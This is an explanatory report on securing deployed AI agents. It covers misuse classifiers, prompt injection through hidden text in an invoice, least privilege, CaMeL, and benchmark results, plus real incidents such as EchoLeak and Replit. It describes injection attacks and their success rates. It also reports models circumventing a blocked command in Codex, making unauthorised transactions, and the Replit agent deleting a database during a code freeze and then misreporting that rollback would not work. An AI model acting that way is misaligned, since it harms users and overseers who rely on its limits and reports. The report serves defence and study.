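Developers reply that classifiers do not have to work alone. Fable 5 combines them with a model trained to refuse and with later analysis of misuse. If two layers each let through 5% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.25% get past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. A deployer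 may gain much less from combining two similar products.

Developers can also update classifiers faster than they can retrain a frontier model. Anthropic had its new Fable 5 classifier ready in less than three weeks, but the increase in false positives shows the risk of moving quickly. A deployer with its own classifier can limit that risk by running each update in the background and comparing its flags with the old version's before letting the update block anyone.

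Account monitoring can catch attackers who need many attempts. Finding the one high-risk jailbreak in the final Constitutional Classifiers system took 30 hours of work, and someone who repeatedly triggers the classifier during that time is easy to notice. However, attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 when the model returned, through HackerOne, which runs such programmes. A bounty's results depend on who takes part. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage cascade found no jailbreak that made the system answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. However, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and much effort.

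## Trials of limits on an agent's data and tools

Classifiers try to keep harmful text from reaching the model or its user. Deployers can also restrict what the model can do, on the assumption that some harmful text will get through and the model will sometimes obey it. In August 2025, the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote of prompt injection, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Newer models resist injection much better, but some attacks still succeed in tests.

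A company might use an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads them in a mailbox, compares them with purchase orders, looks up each supplier's bank account and pays. If a PDF arrives with hidden text saying that a supplier has changed banks and instructing the agent to update the records, an agent with full access to the mailbox, the supplier register and the bank could pay a thief. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

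### Text that stays in the conversation

The agent might read the PDF at turn 2 and do nothing wrong. But the hidden text stays in the conversation history, so the model receives it again at turn 15, when an employee writes "pay everything due this week".

Each turn after the agent reads the document gives the attacker another chance. If the model had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying the attacker's text at each turn, it would have about an 18% chance of obeying at least once in 40 turns. The turns are not really independent, since the text can do little until somebody asks for a payment, but a test that ends one turn after the agent reads the document will miss delayed failures.

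Compaction can make matters worse. A summary might keep the claim that the supplier has a new account but omit that it came from a PDF, and the model would then treat it as fact. The summary might also drop an instruction to ask before paying, as happened to the email agent that Wang and colleagues tested. If the agent saves the false account number to long-term memory, the number can reappear in a conversation weeks later, even after the email is deleted. Researchers now study this as a separate security problem, for example in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026).

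A deployer can start a new conversation for each invoice, store each remembered fact with its source, and keep permissions in software so that they aren't lost when a conversation is summarized.

### The invoice agent under five limits

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent has to read one mail folder, the purchase orders and the supplier register, and to request payments. It doesn't need to edit the register or forward email. The payment tool can also be restricted so that it accepts a supplier number and looks up the bank account itself. The model then has no way to enter the thief's account. A dishonest supplier could still use hidden text to obtain an inflated payment or a second one.

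Separation keeps the component that reads untrusted text apart from the one that can act. For example, a model with no tools reads an invoice PDF and returns an invoice number, a supplier number, an amount and a date. Ordinary software rejects anything else. The component that requests payments receives only those four values, so a paragraph hidden in the PDF can't reach it, though the amount may still be wrong.

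A deny-by-default check is software outside the model that refuses every tool call unless a rule permits it. For the invoice agent, a rule might permit a payment only if the amount matches an open, unpaid purchase order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises checking each call against the permissions of the user the agent is working for, so that an agent helping a junior clerk can't pay more than the clerk could. People can write these rules, or a second model can derive them from the user's request, according to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). Using a second model saves labour, but it can write a bad rule. It should never be given the invoice.

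An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage from opening files and running code. The company could open each PDF on a temporary machine that has no internet connection or bank password, and delete the machine afterwards. Some tasks require running commands outside the sandbox. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews some of these commands and can block them. OpenAI tested what its models did after a command was blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get around the block in any run. If a model does try to get around blocks, the deployer can stop the run after a command is blocked.

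The last limit is human approval, and TechRepublic lists payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations among the actions that should always require it. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the payment request and the company's own records, because a fooled agent might make a bad payment sound safe.

| Limits in place | What hidden text in an invoice could still achieve |
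|---|---|
| None | Redirect payments, change records, forward private email |
| Least privilege | Inflate or repeat a payment to a registered supplier |
| + separate reader | Put a wrong value in one of the four fields |
| + tool-call checks | Put in a wrong value that happens to satisfy the rules |
| + isolated environment | The same, without lasting effects on the machine |
| + human approval | Whatever the approver overlooks |

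### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds separation and tool-call checks into the agent's design. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe it as a leading defence of the "dual-LLM" kind, in which one model plans and another reads. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice if it matches the purchase order. The work then proceeds in four steps:

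1. A planning model sees the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, compares it with the purchase order and, if they match, pays.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the amount from the PDF.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it.
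4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy for that tool and blocks the call if they don't satisfy it.

The plan provides a guarantee that can be written as

actions(*r*, *d*) ⊆ plan(*r*), for every document *d*

where *r* is the trusted request and *d* is the untrusted document. The document can affect the values in the program and which of its branches runs, but it can't add a step. If the program contains no command to edit the supplier register, no wording in the PDF can produce one. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the planning model never reads it.

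Labels deal with the values. When the program combines two values, the result inherits the sources of both:

sources(*a* combined with *b*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

A policy might require that a payee's account number come only from the supplier register. An account number copied from an invoice PDF would carry the label "invoice", so the software would refuse the payment. Labels can also help keep private data from leaving. For instance, the software could block an email to an outsider if any part of it came from the payroll file.

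Labels can also block legitimate work. Suppose the program reads the supplier's name from the invoice and uses it to find the account number in the register. The number comes from the register, but the invoice determined which row the program looked up, so strict tracking gives the number both labels and the policy stops a valid payment. The developer then has to write an exception. Garby and Gordon warn that such exceptions are hard to audit and that flow tracking is easy to get wrong at its boundaries.

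### Tasks completed on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark gives an agent ordinary tasks and plants instructions in the data its tools return. It records whether the agent completed the user's task, which researchers call utility, separately from whether the attacker succeeded. According to VentureBeat, it has 97 tasks.

Garby and Gordon report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. That is a large loss, although banking is probably an unfavourable setting because so many of its tasks involve moving money based on something the agent has just read. A company could accept the loss if staff can take over the blocked tasks, but it would then automate much less than it planned.

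Garby and Gordon's agent always enforces its labels. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs (0.15%). Garby and Gordon proved the underlying rules sound in Lean, a proof checker. The two successful attacks don't necessarily contradict the proof, which covers only what the labels and policies express. The result suggests that much of CaMeL's loss in completed tasks is avoidable, but Garby and Gordon were testing their own design, and banking is only one kind of work.

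*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* describes a looser form of tracking that lets agents process untrusted data freely and blocks only specific dangerous destinations. This should interrupt fewer tasks, but it depends on the deployer listing every dangerous destination.

Many products don't need a general planner. A 2025 paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs that give up some flexibility for security. For example, an agent can choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing their results, or process each document separately and return only a yes or no. It can also drop a document from the conversation after extracting what it needs, so that the document can't influence later turns. These designs minimize the opportunity for untrusted text to trigger an action with serious consequences. This approach suits the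 invoice agent, which does the same few things every day, but not an assistant that must "deal with whatever is in my inbox," because that assistant's instructions are in the untrusted text.

### Injection results for current models

Limits on an agent's data and tools matter more the more often the model obeys injected text. Developers used to publish little about how often this happens. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for three models or model families from the first half of 2026. It found that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 against injection on four surfaces (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on one, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

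Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that organises public competitions in attacking AI agents. The benchmark uses about 1,800 attacks from those competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use, where a model operates a graphical interface. The figures below are the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

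| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The comparison between companies is approximate because the two cards used slightly different sets of attacks, and Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on but the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that the competitions had targeted, because the attacks are often tailored to them. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use.

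Scores on this benchmark don't stay comparable for long. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 from Anthropic's earlier results. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic was reporting nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 had more than doubled, probably because the test had changed and not the model.

In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections in outside material, average resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. At that rate, if an attacker sent attacks of similar quality to 1,000 agents running on Astra, about two would obey.

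### Attackers who adapt, with safeguards on and off

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with and without its injection safeguards, which include probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, it also turned on "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The coding and computer-use attackers had practised on the test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. The browser attacks were developed against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario.

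| Surface | Attempts that succeeded, off → on | Scenarios with any success, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test, because real attackers rarely know the target so well or can make 200 attempts unnoticed. The browser result is encouraging, but nobody had adapted the browser attacks to auto mode.

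The misuse classifiers described earlier had an unexpected effect on the coding results. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, which suggests that Opus 4.8 followed roughly 89% of the injections it received (56.87% divided by 64%). None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted those. Deployers that set up a fallback model should test it against injection too.

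Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that these blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 in early testing of Anthropic's own products. If blocks fall similarly for coding agents, fewer of their requests will go to the weaker model.

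Progress has been uneven between coding and computer use. In February, according to VentureBeat, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test, even with 200 attempts, but in computer use they succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Fable 5.1 did far better in computer use. Coding, which had looked solved, became the weak point after Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. That attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on and safeguards off.

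Newer or more expensive models aren't always more robust. The same attempts succeeded 19.47% of the time against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, far less often than against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Resistance to injection can also improve while another protection weakens. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but with production safeguards off it refused openly malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested.

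Most of these safeguards are part of the model developer's own products. A company that builds an invoice agent on the API should find out which ones apply to its agent. Until then, it should base its plans on the results measured with safeguards off.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access by mistake. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. It then repeated the test with a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when the model should stop and ask the user.

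| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without → with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little. Even with it, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of relevant cases. These tests are deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower, but the policy is still text the model can misapply. If the payment system itself blocks any payment a clerk hasn't approved, the agent can't skip the approval.

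### What the limits cost

An agent with limited access can no longer do some tasks. The invoice agent can't update a supplier's address, even when the supplier really has moved, so an employee has to do it. The limits also create work for engineers, who have to write a rule for each tool and revise it when the business changes. A system like CaMeL also needs correct labels on every source of data. This work may be manageable for a fixed workflow with five tools, but it is much harder for a general assistant connected to the whole company.

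Approval takes time and attention. If the company pays 400 invoices a week and a clerk spends two minutes on each, approvals take more than 13 hours a week. If one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, the clerk will see one about every five weeks and may by then be approving everything without reading it. Sending the clerk only the 5% of payments that are unusually large or go to a new supplier would reduce the work to 40 minutes a week and make the clerk more likely to read each request carefully. Only the other checks could then catch fraud in the remaining payments, so the company also needs a limit on the total that the agent can pay without approval.

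None of these limits prevents a wrong answer that involves no forbidden action. Suppose a manager asks whether a supplier's contract allows a price rise, and hidden text in the contract leads the reading model to answer yes. The answer passes every check because it correctly carries the label "contract", uses no restricted tool and goes to somebody entitled to see it. The company then overpays, as it would if the model had misread the contract by accident. Showing the relevant clause beside the answer gives the manager a chance to notice the error, provided that software copies the clause from the contract rather than having the model retype it.

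## Records of deployed systems that failed

Researchers set out to cause or measure most of the failures described so far. Courts, companies and security researchers have also documented some failures that reached real users. The five cases here involve an airline's website, a consumer chatbot, an office assistant, a coding agent and a cryptocurrency exchange. They differ widely in how much harm they did and how much the model was to blame.

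### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

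The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and there is no evidence that the employee who took the call mentioned the restriction.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer won a claim of negligent misrepresentation against the airline. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything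 on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Under the ruling, a company is liable for a wrong answer only if it failed to take reasonable care. A deployer that had tested its assistant on common questions and kept the results would have some evidence of that care. A link to the right page was not enough, since the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Courts elsewhere need not follow a small-claims decision, but a company would be unwise to assume they will be more lenient.

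The Air Canada case is much weaker evidence about language models. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may have come from a script. Air Canada lacked a check that the chatbot and the website gave the same policy. The only record of a repair is an email in which an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

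### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

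Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, reports that OpenAI's statement followed news of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" but did not say whether the weakness had contributed to any of them.

A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own safeguards, so OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the problem occurs outside laboratories. OpenAI didn't say how often it occurs or how long a conversation has to be before it does.

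According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further training and a feature called safety summaries. A separate model writes these short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They can alert ChatGPT to warning signs from a previous conversation when an ambiguous request might otherwise look harmless.

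In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these gains are hard to interpret. A rate can't rise by half and stay within 100% unless it began at or below

100% / 1.5 ≈ 67%

so the May tests must have been much harder than the one on which GPT-5 had scored over 95%. Both figures can be accurate, but neither estimates how ChatGPT behaves with ordinary users.

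The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. The lower accuracy score matters because an error about a person could affect later conversations. OpenAI reduces the risk by keeping the summaries for only a limited time.

Most business assistants aren't meant for conversations about suicide, but a distressed customer can write to any chat window. A deployer can use software to monitor the whole conversation and bring in a trained person, so that a safe response doesn't depend only on how the model behaves late in a long conversation.

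### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let an outsider extract this data by sending one email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past a Microsoft classifier built to detect prompt injection and then several controls on what could leave the product, according to Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025).

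Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product that companies were using, though it had no known victims.

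Copilot could read private data, took in text from outsiders, and had a way to send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and had already seen similar flaws in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three features prevents this kind of theft. An office assistant that can't read private files or incoming email is not much use, so the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

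Most of the fixes Reddy and Gujral propose follow this reasoning. They recommend separating trusted from untrusted text, basing access on where information came from, and strictly controlling which outside addresses the product can contact. They also recommend better filters, though the failure of Microsoft's classifier shows why filters need other controls to back them up.

Companies that used Copilot could not have made these repairs themselves. They depended on Microsoft for the about four months between the report and the fix, much as companies using Claude Fable 5 depended on Anthropic during its suspension. They could limit the files Copilot could reach, so that a leak would have exposed less.

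### The Replit agent and the code freeze

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that after nine days of work he told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that it had erased the database.

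The agent then told Lemkin that the rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work in this case. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data. According to Replit's description of the feature, quoted in The Stack, rollback covered database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

A code freeze is a "do not" rule, and in the tests described earlier, models followed such rules less reliably as conversations grew longer. Nine days of work could also easily fill a context window, and compaction might have dropped the instruction. But the agent might also have still had the instruction in its context and violated it anyway. Only the full record of what the model received would show whether the instruction was still there.

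The agent's own explanation doesn't reliably show why it deleted the data. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the damage at 95 out of 100, Tom's Hardware reports. A model produces such an explanation the same way it produces any other reply, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Companies investigating a failure should use the log of tool calls and treat the model's account as a guess.

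The missing safeguard is much clearer than the cause. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separation is the strongest of these fixes, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it doesn't follow the instruction.

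### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. A Reuters article, The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, gives the sequence from the company's initial report:

1. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
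2. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

The thieves emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still taking other currencies nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance and the issuers of the stolen tokens froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to repay its customers and had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

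In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the attack was that the victim had AI. He lists the other elements, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission, and concludes that "None of it required a model". Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his main advice, to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, doesn't require buying it. He says this would have stopped the attack whether or not the engineer noticed anything wrong.

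Binance's account of the sequence of events supports most of this argument. Fake interviews and tampered downloads are old techniques, and the hackers already controlled an employee's computer when they used the AI tool. The tool may have obeyed someone who appeared to be a colleague, in which case a model that resisted every prompt injection would have done the same.

The over-broad permission is harder to separate from AI. Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said in November that the company had loosened some employee permissions during its push to adopt AI that year (EconoTimes, *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, 2026). She also said that excessive access granted with the internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft, though investigators had not established the final technical cause (InternetUA, *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами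 для ШІ*, 2026). If she is right, adopting AI weakened Binance's defences through over-broad permissions, which Segal's list counts as an ordinary weakness.

Press coverage can misidentify the cause of a failure. The headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the hack to vibe coding, which means building software by instructing an AI. In June, the employee involved was trying to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of a different program, and faulty AI-written code was not involved.

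Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). It is also restricting employees to the information their jobs require, setting up isolated environments on company devices and bringing in three outside firms for audits. After the theft, it tested staff with simulated phishing and warned the seven who failed that they could lose their jobs if they failed again. For real incidents, by contrast, Segal thinks companies should promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting that they were tricked, because an employee who was tricked while looking for another job has a personal reason to keep quiet.

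### What would have prevented each failure

The table sorts the cases by the kind of improvement that would probably have prevented the failure or made it harmless.

| Case | A better model | A better product design | Ordinary security practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Unclear, because the chatbot may not have used a language model | Yes: take the answer from the policy page | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes, in part | In part: watch the whole conversation and bring in people | No |
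| EchoLeak | Less likely to succeed, but still possible | Yes: keep outsiders' text apart from private data | In part: restrict where data can go |
| Replit | Perhaps | Yes: enforce the freeze in software | Yes: keep test and live databases apart |
| Binance | Probably not | In part: limit what the AI tool can reach | Yes: isolate unfamiliar code and restrict permissions |

ChatGPT is the only case where the model's own behaviour was clearly central and other measures could only partly help. A chat product has few actions to restrict, because the harm comes from the words themselves. In the Replit and Binance cases, the systems could delete data or help someone get access to money, so limits outside the model would have worked even if the model had behaved just as badly.

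Some entries are debatable. Software companies ordinarily separate test and live databases, but some of Replit's customers have never heard of the practice, so Replit has to build it into the product for them. A much better model might also have refused to delete Lemkin's database, and newer models make fewer destructive mistakes in tests. But a company can't check in advance that a model will always refuse, while it can easily check whether the agent has a password for the live database.

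The table also covers only five selected cases, so it can't show what share of all failures each improvement would prevent. Wrong answers that nobody challenged would mostly belong in the first two columns, and they may far outnumber thefts and deletions.

### Why public incidents don't give a failure rate

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen in a real product. It can also show how the failure happened, such as through an email that Copilot read or a freeze that existed only in the chat, so deployers can check their own systems for the same weakness. Incident records alone can't show how often a failure happens, because they leave out the conversations in which it could have happened but didn't.

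The number of failures is incomplete too:

public incidents = failures × share noticed × share of those disclosed

Suppose two companies each handle a million conversations. The first has 1,000 failures, notices 10% of them and discloses 1% of those it notices, so one becomes public. The second has 100 failures, notices 50% and discloses 10% of those it notices, so five become public. Judged by public incidents, the second company looks five times worse, although its product fails a tenth as often.

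The way the five cases became public suggests that many failures go unrecorded. Moffatt brought a claim over a few hundred dollars, which most customers wouldn't bother to do. Lemkin had an audience on social media. Researchers found EchoLeak and reported it. OpenAI made its statement after a lawsuit, and Binance could hardly have hidden a theft that forced it to suspend withdrawals. If an assistant gave a thousand customers the wrong delivery date, the failure would probably never appear in a public record.

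Records can also be wrong about the incidents they include. The OECD's monitor publishes AI-generated summaries, and its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin got the data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* more carefully says that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database, but its headline also mentions the loss and not the recovery. Even the Air Canada ruling contains an error. The two fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal calculated the damages from C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.

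### What conversation logs add

Logs include the conversations that went well, so they can supply the total number of conversations, which records of failures lack. They can also show how often users' messages are incomplete on their own, as most were in the real conversations that Huang, Choshen and colleagues studied.

That does not mean most users leave out something important, because a request like "Make it shorter" is incomplete by itself but clear after a draft. That study also does not show how long conversations run at a particular bank or shop, so the company has to measure this for itself.

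A deployer can combine its logs with an incident to estimate how many other customers the same fault affected. Suppose an airline learns of one wrong answer about bereavement fares and finds 2,000 conversations on that subject. Staff read a random 200 and find the same mistake in 12, or 6%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.033

or about 3.3 points either way. The airline can then estimate that the chatbot misled about 120 customers, and probably between 50 and 190. It can contact them, and it can turn the 12 conversations into tests that every later version has to pass.

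OpenAI followed a similar process with an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI says it paused access, built new tests from what staff had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under continued monitoring. A shop could do the same on a smaller scale by first giving a new assistant to a few per cent of its customers and having staff read those conversations before releasing it to everyone else.

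## What practitioners report and what standards ask

Few companies publish their AI agents' logs, so researchers studying how businesses run them usually have to ask. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, and surveyed people who build such systems. The survey drew 306 valid responses, but the main results come from the 86 that described an agent in production or in a pilot. The work ran from April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

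### Agents that stop and ask

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Such limits make sense because small errors add up over many steps.

People also do most of the checking. Of the respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had experts, operators or users review the agent's output, 52% used a second model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. (They could name more than one method.) Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. A team that builds a coding agent can compile the program and run its tests, but most others have no such quick check. One team, whose agent helped clinicians get approval from insurers, learned of mistakes only through lost money or delayed approvals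 for patients.

Every interviewed team that used a judge model also used human reviewers. On some teams, the judge gave each reply a confidence score, and experts then read the low-scoring replies and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is worth the effort because without it nobody would notice the judge's errors on high-scoring replies.

When asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose "core technical performance", 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle, but "core technical performance" also includes robustness and scalability, so fewer than 38% may have meant reliability.

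The teams mostly dealt with unreliable models by restricting them. Sixteen of the 20 laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One team's agent could investigate a fault and write a report for engineers but could not change the live system, and another team's agent had only the access rights of the user it was helping. Just over half of the surveyed agents mainly served the company's own employees, who can notice a mistake before it reaches a customer. The interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security and relied on these same restrictions to keep their systems secure. That is weak protection, given that 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential information.

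### A survey from August 2026

Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a VentureBeat survey of 140 people in August. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% said they already let certain low-risk agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, and another 24% were building towards this within a year. The combined share of 56% was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%.

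A 19-point fall in one month looks suspicious. The larger share of people with the final say on buying AI (53% in August, up from 44%) can't explain it. In July these buyers were more permissive than everyone else, at 88%, so the increase should have raised the total. Their own figure dropped to 61% in August. The two groups may still have differed in some unrecorded way, because they were separate sets of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members.

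The 2025 and 2026 surveys used different questions, so they can't show a trend, but most companies in both kept people closely involved. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar pattern at banks, utilities and other companies outside the technology industry. DBS Bank, for instance, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.

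The August survey also asked about failures. Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or feature had passed its tests and then failed a customer. This is not the failure rate of a typical release. If one release in ten went wrong in this way, a company with nine releases would have a 61% chance of at least one such failure:

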